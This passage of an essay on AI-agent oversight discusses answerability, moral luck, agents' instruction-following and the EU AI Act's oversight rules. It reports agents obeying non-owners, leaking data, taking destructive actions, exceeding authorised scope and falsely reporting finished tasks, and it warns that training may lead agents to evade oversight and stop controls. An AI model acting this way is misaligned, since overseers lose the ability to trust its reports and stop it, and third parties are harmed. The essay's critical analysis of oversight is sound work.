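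She owes the explanation to the people whose interests her job obliged her to protect, such as a student whom the agent kept turning away or the collaborator whose draft leaked. They can demand it even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. She may then have to show that the harm fell outside her duties or that the agent did not cause it. If she can't, she should acknowledge the harm or apologise.

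The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where people can be liable for some offences without intention or negligence. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to extending this to answerability, because he holds that someone can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The principal had no chance to react at the moment of the leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. She was already responding to the reasons against leaking confidential work when she wrote an agenda that protects it.

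This reply works for types of harm that the principal could expect, such as leaks. It is weaker for types that nobody had thought of, because she had no earlier chance to take precautions against them either. Baum and colleagues limit her answerability to harms that her role required her to guard against, so the difficult cases depend on how that role is defined.

Strict answerability gives the collaborator someone to ask, though not necessarily a good answer, and so closes one of the accountability gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described. In one respect it is easier to satisfy than the tracing condition, because the principal owes an explanation even if she never understood the agent. A company could therefore make a junior employee answer for an agent that its managers chose. Baum and colleagues offer some protection against this by separating the principal's failures from those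 of the company that supplied the agent.

| What fails | In the secretary example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentions students | The principal |
| Translation | The software reduces "students first" to a rule that misses most of them | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the right agenda and declines students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The principal never reads the records, or nobody could read them | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

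Sometimes the provider and the principal both have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues say that the provider's responsibility does not reduce the principal's, so each owes a full explanation. They think deciding the order in which people should make their demands is a tractable governance problem. But a student may struggle to get an explanation if the principal and the provider each refer the student to the other.

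The analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out cases in which several people share the supervision, the principal is an institution, or agents negotiate with one another. This excludes many likely business uses, such as a company running hundreds of agents that pass work between departments.

### Moral luck and control on paper

People often judge an action partly by results that depended on chance. If two drivers run the same red light and only one hits a pedestrian, others blame that driver far more. Philosophers call this moral luck. It seems to apply to agendas too, because two principals could write identical agendas and only one of them might face the case that both overlooked.

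Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal does not remove luck. The principal depends less on whether the agent happens to act well in a particular case, and more on whether her agenda happened to anticipate what the cases would involve. They reply that her duty to answer does not depend on luck, because she has it however the cases turn out. Luck may still affect whether she can give a justification, has to offer an excuse or is open to blame.

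The reply is correct but incomplete, because luck also affects who has to explain herself in practice. Nobody will demand an explanation from a principal whose omission caused no harm. Regular inspection reduces this unfairness a little, since a principal may find her omission before it harms anyone.

The other worry is that an agenda could create an illusion of control. A company could write an impressive document, hold a monthly review and change nothing. Longo describes how organisations turn principles into audit trails and checklists, and thinks people should ask whether these support human judgement or "merely demonstrate control on paper". Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal doesn't rule out such an illusion, but claim that it makes one easier to detect, because an outsider can see whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone compares the agent's behaviour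 with them. An outsider could also ask what the last ten inspections changed, because if they changed nothing, either the agent is unusually good or nobody is really inspecting it.

Even a conscientious principal may struggle to review the agent's records. At 320 items a day, a five-day week produces 1,600 records, and people have trouble sustaining the attention needed to check a reliable machine. She will probably need software to summarise them, but if the agent writes its own summary, she is relying on the system she is supposed to be checking.

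*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracking and tracing to ethics research done with AI. It asks researchers to document how their own reasons shaped what the models produced, so that readers can judge the work. Reconstructing these records later proved impractical, so the models compiled them right after each working session, under the author's direction. This makes it feasible to keep detailed records. But a model that misunderstood the author's reasons might also misdescribe them in the record, so somebody needs to compare at least a sample with the original exchanges.

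### How well agents keep to instructions

The proposal depends on agents doing what their agendas require. Baum and colleagues call the record so far "sobering". They cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried to make working agents fail. The paper catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they were using. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

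Such a study shows what can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary use, because the testers were looking for failures. The false reports are the most damaging to the idea of a normative agenda. If an agent falsely tells its principal that it has contacted every student, she has no reason to change anything. Anyone inspecting the agent's work therefore has to use evidence that the agent does not produce, such as the calendar and the mail server's log.

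Agents may also fail to notice that a consideration applies. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models do well on tidy ethical examples but have difficulty picking out the morally relevant features of a situation with a lot of irrelevant detail. A week of real correspondence is full of such detail, and a student's request for "a quick chat" may give little sign that she is thinking of leaving the university.

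On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than its users interrupted it. Anthropic considers this a form of oversight, but warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A written rule for when to ask for help is useful only if the agent recognises the situations it covers, and the number of questions the agent asked doesn't show how many necessary ones it failed to ask.

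In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems during security tests. These companies understand the agents as well as anyone does, which suggests that careful instructions are not enough without effective containment.

Baum and colleagues conclude from the evidence that current systems do not meet the three demands in any substantial sense. They argue that if people cannot oversee high-risk agents effectively without an agenda, and the technology cannot yet support one, people should wait to deploy these agents. They reject the alternative of relaxing the demands so that existing products pass.

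This conclusion applies to high-risk systems, so a professor could still let an agent schedule her meetings. The conclusion is also hard to apply without a threshold for failures. No agent or human secretary follows every instruction, so somebody has to decide how many failures are tolerable for each use, and Baum and colleagues don't offer a figure.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge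 must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action, except with systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A user of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The exception suggests that legislators deliberately chose not to require approval of individual decisions elsewhere.

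Baum and colleagues argue that control through an agenda is compatible with Article 14. They connect inspectability with the ability to understand and monitor the system, articulability with the ability to interpret its output, and modifiability, together with containment, with the ability to override and stop it. The first connection is convincing, but the second is weaker because articulability is about expressing the principal's reasons, not interpreting the agent's output. Revising next week's agenda also does not reverse what the agent did today, so overriding and stopping the agent depends mostly on containment.

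An agenda without any means of intervention would therefore probably not satisfy the law, but one combined with monitoring and a working stop control might. Baum and colleagues present the agenda as an addition to direct intervention, and they leave open whether every deployment that fails to meet their demands would also break the law.

It is also unclear who would have to write the agenda. Article 14 applies to providers, while another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent people. Baum and colleagues think the agenda could be part of this duty. But a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on a provider's duties, and nobody has settled whether writing an agenda counts as a substantial modification.

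The agent may also change as it operates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It recommends that providers first list every action an agent can take in the outside world. The European Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary, but under its draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole.

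These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet European safety rules. Until then, companies may deploy high-risk agents without meeting the Act's oversight requirements, whereas Baum and colleagues wanted deployment to wait until effective oversight was possible.

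### Whether a person must be able to interrupt

Some writers want people to keep more direct control than an agenda gives them. *Human-controllable AI* proposes matching a system's authority to the risk of its task. A system could handle routine work, such as basic customer support, by itself. Where the risk is moderate, it could only make suggestions under human supervision, and in high-risk operations a human would always make the final decision.

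This rule is reasonable for single decisions with serious consequences, such as those of a surgical robot. It helps much less with an agent whose actions are harmful only in combination. Declining one meeting is low-risk by any measure, so the rule would give the secretary agent full authority to decline meetings, which is what led to the neglect of the students.

A more modest demand is that people be able to interrupt an agent at any time, whether or not they approve its actions. According to Baum and colleagues, who cite it with approval, *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) argues that designers should treat the ability to interrupt and override a running system as a main objective alongside alignment. Anthropic likewise says that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

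There is little reason to oppose this demand when the agent works on a computer. Such agents seldom face the split-second emergencies that make interruption pointless for an airbag or a missile defence, and they may misread their agenda or meet a situation it does not cover. But a person can interrupt only once she notices the problem, and the neglect of the students became visible only at the end of the week. Escalation triggers and frequent inspection are meant to give her a reason to intervene sooner.

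Agents also need to be designed so that they can be interrupted safely. If the principal stops the secretary agent after it has cancelled a student's appointment but before it has booked a new one, the student may be worse off than if the agent had finished. The agent needs points at which it can stop without leaving a task half done, and a short delay before it sends each email would give the principal time to use them. The agent should also have no access to the stop control, since *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may lead agents to evade oversight.
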